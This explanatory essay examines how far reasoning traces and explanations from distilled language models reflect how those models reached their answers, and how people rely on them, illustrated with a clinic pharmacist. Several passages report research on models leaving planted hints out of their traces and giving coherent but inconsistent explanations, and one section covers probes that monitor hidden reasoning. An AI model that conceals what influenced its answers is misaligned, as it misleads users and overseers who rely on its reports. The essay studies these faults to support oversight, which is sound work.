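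Hint tests on larger reasoning models give widely varying results. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of the students above, did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not a sign of a faithful one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and reports tests of the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with published parameters, where acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Of the six kinds of hint, those that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, at 35.5%.

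None of Young's 12 models is listed as distilled, so the higher figures may not apply to distilled models. The rates also depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched the responses for keywords and found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the trace contains. Either way, a user whose provider withholds the trace would usually not learn about the hint, even if the trace acknowledged it fully.

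Hints test only for causes that a researcher thought to plant. Some of a model's computation may never appear in words. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that several large models did better on artificial tasks such as multiplication when meaningless filler text came before the answer, although written reasoning helped much more.

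### From "the steps read well" to "the answer is right"

A pharmacist who reads seven sensible steps and then accepts B is relying on an argument with several parts:

1. The steps read well, so they are true.
2. They are true, so they support B.
3. They support B, so B is right.

Reasoning steps that read well are often false. Many of the false steps in the medical study named the right kind of disease but then overstated an association or wrongly ruled something out. Noticing such an error usually takes more knowledge of the subject than the student model has, and readers with that knowledge have less need of the model.

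True steps may not support the answer. In the simplest case, seen in the CoTemp QA experiment, the trace quotes the right entry but the student then gives a different answer. Anyone can catch this by comparing the last step with the answer. A missing step is much harder to notice. Suppose the pharmacist asks which painkiller to give a patient with severe liver disease, and the student recommends paracetamol because it is gentle on the stomach and does not affect platelets. Both reasons are true, but the trace does not address the patient's liver disease.

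How far users can rely on the written reasoning depends on the subject. If the steps are true and prove the answer, as in a valid mathematical proof, the answer is correct even if the steps don't show how the model reached it. Process supervision works best in subjects like this.

In medicine, true steps usually make an answer likely without proving it. The pharmacist then has to assume that the student considered the other relevant facts and would have mentioned any that pointed elsewhere. Faithfulness therefore still matters, because this is an assumption about how the student reached its answer. A student that started from a colleague's guess that the answer was codeine could probably find several true statements about the drug's risks. The pharmacist would read a one-sided case without knowing that the student had never worked out the case for ibuprofen.

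None of this makes a trace worthless as evidence. The medical study allows a rough estimate of what a reader gains by checking one randomly chosen step against a reliable source. The distilled student's steps were false 37.5% of the time on questions that both versions got right, and 74.8% of the time on questions that both got wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{false step})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{false step})} = \frac{0.87}{0.13} \times \frac{0.375}{0.748} \approx 3.4$$

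so finding a false step lowers the chance that "B, 87%" is right to about 77%. Finding a true one raises it to about 94%, just short of the clinic's 95% threshold. Both changes are probably too large, because the judge that produced these rates knew the right answers and had an easier time finding fault with steps towards wrong ones.

The pharmacist also should not reject every answer whose trace contains a false step. If each step were wrong independently, at the error rate for traces that reach right answers, only about 4% of seven-step traces with right answers would be free of errors. Errors probably cluster in certain traces, which would make the real share higher, but a strict rule would still reject many right answers. Looking up the warfarin interaction takes no longer than checking one of the seven steps.

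## Substitutes for missing reasoning

The clinic's original student writes no steps at all. Suppose the vendor responds to complaints about this by adding a "Why?" button. The pharmacist presses it under "B, 87%" and reads that ibuprofen interferes with platelets and irritates the stomach, so it makes bleeding more likely in a patient who takes warfarin. The paragraph is true. It is also a substitute explanation, which means anything a vendor or user puts in place of reasoning that the user cannot see, and it may have nothing to do with how the student chose B. That depends largely on what the paragraph was made from:

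| Substitute | Made from | What it can reveal about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's summary | A hidden trace | Some of what the trace contains, if there is a trace |
| Student's explanation after answering | The question, the answer and the student's own parameters | Possibly some of its criteria |
| Teacher's explanation | The question, the answer and the teacher's parameters | Nothing directly |
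| Recorded steps | The student's answers to smaller questions | How those answers led to the conclusion, but not how each one arose |
| Contrasting cases | The student's answers to altered questions | Which parts of the question affect the answer |
| Reading of internal states | The student's activations | Whether they show a property that somebody chose to look for |

### Explaining an answer from the outside

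Suppose two student models both choose ibuprofen. One has learned how painkillers affect bleeding. The other has learned only that "ibuprofen" is usually the answer when a question mentions warfarin. If the "Why?" button sends the question and answer to another model for an explanation, the pharmacist will see the same paragraph for both students. When the next question asks which painkiller is safest with warfarin, the second student will choose ibuprofen again, and the pharmacist could not have predicted this from the paragraph.

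In symbols, let $r$ be the route by which the student reached answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $e$ be an explanation built only from $x$ and $y$. Then

$$P(r \mid x, y, e) = P(r \mid x, y)$$

The explanation may help a reader to notice something that the question and answer already implied, but it adds no information about the route.

The student model's explanation can still justify its answer. A good argument for ibuprofen holds no matter who wrote it, and the pharmacist can check this one against a reference book. But it would be a mistake to also treat the explanation as evidence that the model understands bleeding and will get the next question right.

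A provider's summary is different because it is based on the model's reasoning trace. It can contain information about how the model reached its answer, but only if the trace does, and a summary of an unfaithful trace will usually be unfaithful too. A summary also omits parts of the trace. Young's keyword search found signs of a planted hint in far more traces than final answers, and a summary could easily leave out the sentence that mentions the hint. Users can't compare the summary with a trace that the provider withholds, but the provider or an auditor could plant hints and count how many of those acknowledged in the traces are also acknowledged in the summaries. If the model acknowledges 40% of the hints in its traces and the summaries include half of those acknowledgments, users learn about only 20% of the hints.

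The clinic's student model has no reasoning trace to summarise. If a vendor offers a "summary of the model's reasoning" for such a model, that summary is an explanation written after the answer.

### Predicting the student's next answer

A user can test any of these explanations without seeing the reasoning. If an explanation describes what the student's answer depended on, it should help the user predict how the student will answer when the question changes. For example, the pharmacist's paragraph implies that if naproxen replaces ibuprofen in the list of options, the student will choose naproxen, which affects platelets and the stomach similarly.

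Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this property counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a different question or decides that the explanation gives no basis for a guess. An explanation is precise if those inferences match the model's answers. It is general if it supports inferences about many different questions, not just near-copies of the original.

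Precision alone can flatter an explanation, since readers may predict well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each predictor guess twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the remaining gap to perfect prediction that the explanation closes:

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

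Suppose the pharmacist predicts the student's answers to 100 altered questions and gets 62 right without explanations and 78 right with them. The gain is

$$G = \frac{0.78 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} = \frac{0.16}{0.38} \approx 0.42$$

so the explanations close about 42% of the gap. A hundred questions give only a rough figure. If the explanations corrected 22 predictions and spoiled 6, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 percentage points.

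The pharmacist is predicting the student's answers, whether or not they are right. An explanation that reveals a bad rule ("ibuprofen is always the answer for warfarin") would therefore score very well on this test, as it should, because it helps the pharmacist recognize when to distrust the student.

The choice of altered questions strongly affects how much an explanation helps. Mayne and colleagues recall an example from the 2023 paper, in which a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the two-guess test with both people and language models. Explanations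 helped both groups, but how much depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

### What self-explanations add

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease, and explained each answer. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each tested model's answers to similar questions, which came from real records that differed from the original in at most two details. Reading the explanations improved the predictions for every tested model, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The researchers reached the same conclusion when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

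Part of the gap could not be closed because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would have closed 78% of the gap. The model's explanations closed 36%, so randomness accounts for only some of the remaining 64%.

In 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Nobody could have detected this inconsistency from the first explanation, which was coherent and respectable.

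The rate of misleading explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one, with a similar difference among the Gemma models. This is discouraging for distillation, because students are usually small. The clinic's student may be worse, because it has trained only on answers. Kalwar and colleagues' answer-only student could no longer finish a school arithmetic problem, and a student like that might not write a usable explanation.

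Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped slightly more in all five families. The largest difference was for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap, while other models' explanations closed 31.7%. The smallest was for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models, which had no access to the original model's workings, still closed roughly nine-tenths as much of the gap.

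This is consistent with the equation above because outside explanations can help in other ways. Predictors don't work out everything that a question and an answer imply, so a well-written explanation may help them infer more. The studies of shared errors also suggest that different models tend to use similar criteria, so an explanation of one model's answer is a fair guess about another's.

A good score shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, which is valuable in itself, but not that the explanation came from the student's own process. To test that, the clinic would have to repeat the exercise with explanations from an unrelated model and see whether the student's own explanations do better.

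### Whether the teacher can speak for the student

The vendor could have the teacher write the explanations, because teachers usually write better than their students. The teacher might even predict its student better than the unrelated models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment could, because the student was trained to agree with it, though nobody seems to have tested this. The explanations are least reliable where the two models disagree. If the student chooses ibuprofen where the teacher would have chosen paracetamol, and the vendor's software asks the teacher to explain ibuprofen, the teacher will give reasons that did not lead it to that choice and may have played no part in the student's.

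When the two do agree, the teacher's explanation describes the student's route only if both models work in similar ways inside. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared them on a very simple task, in which the model reads a text containing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and has to continue with 5. The teacher was GPT-2, with 12 layers, and the student was DistilGPT2, with 6. The researchers disabled one component at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the right number over the last one in the text fell. These are the results for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most:

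| What the head does | Fall in the teacher | Fall in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Helps to find the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | No such head |

The student therefore kept most but not all of the teacher's method. It also merged the work of two of the teacher's later blocks into one, and it lacked a block that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number. The student relied more heavily on each remaining head, which Haskins and Adams take as a sign that it is more fragile. Comparisons with BERT models, which have a different architecture, and with much larger Llama models showed the same pattern. Some of this is expected, because each component of a smaller network does a larger share of the work.

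They also propose a score for how similarly two models work. For each pair of matched components $(c_T, c_S)$, it multiplies the similarity of their activations, $S$, by how closely their influence on the task, $I$, agrees, and then averages over all the pairs in $M$:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

GPT-2 and its student scored 0.95, and BERT and its student scored 0.89, although the BERT models were closer in performance. Haskins and Adams conclude that models can perform similarly but compute differently. They are probably right, but this comparison is weak evidence. The BERT models performed similarly partly because neither could do the task well, and the student slightly preferred the wrong number. The scores are also hard to interpret, since GPT-2 and BERT's student scored 0.77 even though that student was not distilled from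 GPT-2.

The teachers and students in this study probably resemble each other more than most do, because at least two of the three students, those of BERT and Llama, began with layers taken from their teachers. A student built on a separate base model starts without its teacher's layers.

Other researchers compare models with a crosscoder, a network that learns one list of features to describe the activations of several models. A feature is a direction in the activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the word "wait". The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations separately, so researchers can see how much each model uses a feature.

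In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) applied this method to three of the Qwen students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Most features were common to the student and its base model, and those that seemed unique to the student included features for self-correction and for checking a calculation. Strengthening a single feature made a student deliberate at great length over 5 minus 1. However, the study compared the students only with their own base models, so it can't show whether the students share features with R1. Some of the features that seemed unique may also not be, because *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* found that most features that seemed specific to one model were not.

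*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does include the teacher in its comparison. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores every token. The researchers took DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and distilled it further from three different teachers. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own, and the student acquired none of them. More than 98% of the student's frequently used features became active more or less often by less than a fifth. Some of the others moved very close to the teacher's level. With one teacher, the student's feature for "wait" became active 35% less often, and that teacher's level was 34% below the original student's.

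So this student already shared most of its features with its teachers before distillation began. The models were closely related, and one of the teachers was a further-trained version of the student. The clinic's vendor used ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text, and Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did create new features. Sharing features also doesn't mean that two models reason alike, since both can have a feature for warfarin and use it differently.

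Some of the most visible changes from distillation may be in style. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained each student several times on teachers that reason at length, and looked for parameter changes that the runs shared. By one measure, these shared changes made up 47% to 72% of the total change. When the researchers removed them, the students used phrases such as "wait" at least 90% less often and wrote short, complete solutions.

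Vendors could try to transfer the teacher's method to the student deliberately. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes training a student to match particular internal mechanisms of its teacher as well as its outputs. Without such training, the pharmacist should treat the teacher's explanation as a second opinion. It may give an excellent reason to choose ibuprofen, but it doesn't describe how the student chose it.

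### Changing the question and splitting the task

The pharmacist can learn what the student's answer depends on by changing the question, without asking any model to explain the answer. If the pharmacist reorders the options and the student still answers "B", it may be responding to the letter. If the pharmacist deletes a colleague's guess and the student no longer chooses ibuprofen, the guess probably affected the answer. These comparisons require access only to the text, and they are direct evidence about the student because it supplies every answer.

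The student can also propose the contrast itself by naming the smallest change that would alter its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates such proposals by whether the change flips the model's answer, how little it alters the text, and whether it involves the words that people consider relevant. The pharmacist can check whether the answer flips by asking one more question with the change made, so a false proposal is unusually easy to catch.

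Contrasting cases can show that a detail matters, but not why. If removing the patient's age changes the answer, the student may be applying a sensible rule about older patients or a crude stereotype. Changing one detail at a time also misses details that can substitute for each other. If a patient takes both warfarin and another blood thinner, deleting either may change nothing, even though the answer depends on there being at least one. A record with 20 details has 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, but over a million possible combinations, too many for the pharmacist to test. The pharmacist should also repeat the original question a few times to see whether the answer varies when nothing has changed.

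Splitting a task into recorded steps reveals more about how a conclusion was reached. In the earlier example of a patient with 12 medicines, the clinic's software could query the student about each of the 66 pairs, save every answer and warn the pharmacist if any answer is "dangerous". The log then accurately shows how the warning arose, because a simple program combined the answers by a known rule. If the student instead reads the 66 answers and writes the conclusion itself, the log is no longer a reliable account, because the student might ignore the answers.

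Each of the 66 answers is still as opaque as "B" was, but it is small enough to check against an interaction table. But errors accumulate. If the student is right about 99% of pairs and its errors are independent, about half of all reviews will contain at least one error. The method also misses dangers that arise only when three drugs are combined, because the software checks only pairs.

### Reading the internal state

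When a student reasons internally, a specialist with access to its activations can look for evidence in them. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026) tested whether losing the written trace makes it harder to detect when a model changed its answer because the question contained a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020".

The experiments used four versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning steps, and two, called CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned through a few internal states that do not correspond to words. CODI and SIM-CoT were distilled from a teacher that writes out its steps. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each internal state back into a written step.

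As in the earlier hint tests, a model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the answer to the hinted one. The researchers then tried to detect this from the hinted response alone. One detector was a language model that read the response, and the other was a probe that read the activations at the answer. The table gives the AUROC on collections of questions that the detectors had not trained on:

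| Version | Arithmetic: text reader | Arithmetic: probe | Common sense: text reader | Common sense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Writes its steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The probe worked about as well on the version that answers directly as on the one that writes its steps, and better on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Their arithmetic results support this well. On common-sense questions, the probes for CODI and SIM-CoT got much worse when the collection of questions changed, so a probe that works in testing may not work on a clinic's questions.

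Written steps helped reveal reliance on a hint mainly when they contradicted the answer. In arithmetic, the last calculation disagreed with the final answer in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it had not. On common-sense questions, which leave more room for a plausible story, the steps omitted the chosen option in 26% of cases with hint reliance and 7% of those without.

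Translating the internal states into words had mixed success. In arithmetic, the recovered text often contained numbers from the calculation. On common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder always produced the same uninformative phrase, which began with "People". If a vendor displayed such text as the student's reasoning, users would learn very little from it.

The experiment also made detection easier than it might be in practice, because the researchers had to fine-tune the models to rely on hints and every hint was the right answer. A trained detector looks for one property chosen in advance, so one that detects hint reliance well would not help the pharmacist find out why the student recommends ibuprofen. If the user already suspects that a particular sentence affected the answer, it is simpler to ask the question again without that sentence and compare the answers. The researchers identified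 hint reliance this way, and the pharmacist could do the same.

### When the law requires an explanation

Sometimes a person has a legal right to an explanation. Suppose an insurer in the European Union uses a student from the same vendor to assess applicants for health cover, and refuses one of them based on its output. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The organisation that used the system (here the insurer) must provide the explanation, not the vendor.

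The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, which includes employment, education and access to essential services such as health insurance. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which is also on the list. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right is subject to exceptions in EU or national law and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A tool that helps a pharmacist choose a painkiller is probably not on the list, although rules for medical devices may cover it.

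Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and delayed Sections 1–3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The delay does not appear to cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. However, the delayed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an insurer might argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

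The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

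The ruling supports the use of contrasting cases. The insurer could run the application again with one detail changed and tell the applicant that the student would have accepted a non-smoker with the same record. Recorded steps would also help, especially in explaining the system's role, because they can show what the student contributed and what an employee decided. Neither Article 86 nor the ruling seems to require the insurer to explain every calculation inside the network.

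An explanation that another model wrote from the application and the refusal would be much harder to defend. It might give good reasons for refusing such an applicant, but the Court's standard concerns the principles actually applied, and the insurer would have no evidence that the student had used those reasons. The same objection applies to the student's own explanation unless the insurer has tested it. If an applicant stopped smoking because the explanation gave smoking as the reason, and was then refused again, they would have a reasonable complaint.

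## How people use confidence scores and explanations

The "87%" confidence score on the clinic's screen and the explanation under the "Why?" button affect a patient only by influencing what the pharmacist does. Appropriate reliance means accepting the student model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

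Suppose the student answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The pharmacist accepts 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, then works out the remaining 14 questions alone, with 60% accuracy. The number of right answers is

$$72 + 0.6 \times 14 = 80.4$$

which is about what the pharmacist would get by accepting everything. If the pharmacist accepts only 4 wrong answers, 24 questions remain, and the total is

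$$72 + 0.6 \times 24 = 86.4$$

The pharmacist rejects 8 right answers in both cases, so under-reliance is the same. The improvement comes from catching ten more errors, and it requires the pharmacist to have a better way to answer those questions. If the pharmacist answered unaided, with 30% accuracy, the total would be 79.2, slightly worse than the student's own score.

### Measuring trust and reliance

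*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adopts a distinction from research on how people use machines, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Researchers measure trust by asking people and reliance by recording what they do, so a clinic that surveys its staff about their trust in the student model will not learn how often they accept its errors. The two measures can give different results. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that set out the claims in a language model's answer and the evidence for them. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly, though a study this small could miss a modest change.

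Acceptance rates can mislead too, because a pharmacist who would have chosen ibuprofen anyway is not relying on the student by accepting B. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed recording the user's own answer first and counting only the cases where user and model differ and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{user switches to the model's right answer}}{\text{user starts wrong, model is right}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{user keeps own right answer}}{\text{user starts right, model is wrong}}$$

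*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a model that cites medical texts and had the chance to revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and the model was wrong. Both rates would be 100% for a perfect user.

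The published counts imply that the model alone got 87.5% of the questions right, so these physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. The study also had no comparison group that looked at each question twice without the model, and a second look alone might have improved the scores a little.

Both measures assess reliance by whether the answer was correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and contrasts it with strategy-graded reliance, which concerns whether relying on the model was a sensible policy. If the pharmacist accepts an answer with a well-calibrated score of 99% and it is wrong, this counts as outcome-graded over-reliance, but the decision may have been reasonable.

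### What readers infer from a model's wording

Many products show no confidence score, so users have to guess from the text how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well they do this. In the first of two experiments, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores from the model's token probabilities, which the participants could not see. The table gives the AUROC for each:

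| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities could be used to tell them apart fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Errors would be rarer in ordinary use.

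In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence followed this wording, but it also rose with length. They were most confident after long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, less confident after short ones, and least confident after a bare statement of about nine words. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, so the extra text did not help readers to recognise errors.

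Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by reanalyzing only the responses where the two already matched. Readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. On questions where they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

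Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy with a similar result. Seeing confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. A pharmacist is better placed than these participants, because a score can prompt them to check the interaction table and find the right answer.

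### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran the largest of these experiments. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers also varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to three sources. This is how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

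| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with the wrong answers more often in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong.

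The best choice for a product depends on how harmful mistakes are. If Theta were right 80% of the time and these rates stayed the same, participants would get about 68% of the questions right with explanations and sources, and 65% with sources alone. But the clinic can refer an answer it rejects, and it counts an error as 20 times worse than a referral. If a referral counts as 1 unit of loss, sources alone would do better, losing about 300 units per 100 answers compared with 328 for explanations and sources together.

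Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't open them. More careful people may also be more likely to open links, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. Although the sources were real and mostly accurate, nearly two-thirds of the people who opened one still answered wrongly.

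People were also more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. A vendor who removes contradictions from the student's explanations without changing the answers may be removing a useful warning.

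Chanda and colleagues found a danger in citations that Kim and colleagues' averages do not show. They asked the physicians to judge whether each cited passage supported the model's answer:

| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

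Most physicians gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already doubted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly, so the table doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. The results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. The sources in that study were mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict the wrong answers. A passage that is about the right drug but never settles the question could easily make a wrong answer seem supported.

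### Showing, summarising or hiding the reasoning

Readers of distillation traces rated long ones as hard to follow, but ratings do not show whether a trace helps anyone to catch an error. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could understand but mostly not solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each format:

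| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards, for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards, for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These figures support a milder claim than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against the answer improve their judgement. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference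 between 54% and 47% could easily be chance. Arguments for and against look promising but need a larger test.

The participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written these without using R1's trace. They said the same of only 56.5% of the actual traces. Half of all the answers were wrong, but participants accepted 87% of them when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 36% when they did not, and judged more accurately. A pharmacist who feels that the "Why?" paragraph explains the student's choice may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong answer than one who finds it confusing.

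Other evidence gives little reason to expect that showing users more of a model's reasoning will solve the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which seeing each step of a model's work made people more critical, but also overloaded them and did not improve their joint performance with the model. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), displaying a chatbot's "thinking" changed how much trust and empathy people perceived when they discussed personal problems with it, but the study examined impressions, not reliance. Medical training does not fully protect users either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

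### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Evidence conflicts on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) offer an economic account of why in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the reward for getting it right. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

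Vasconcelos and colleagues ran experiments with mazes, and the results fit the account. When the mazes were harder, people used the explanations and over-relied on the AI less than when they saw only its answer. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when a right answer earned a larger bonus. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. If so, a clinic can reduce it by changing the effort or the reward.

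Fok and Weld make the stricter claim that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A maze is an exception, because anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it reaches the exit. On this view, even a perfectly faithful account of how the student chose ibuprofen would improve the pharmacist's decision only if it made the answer easier to check.

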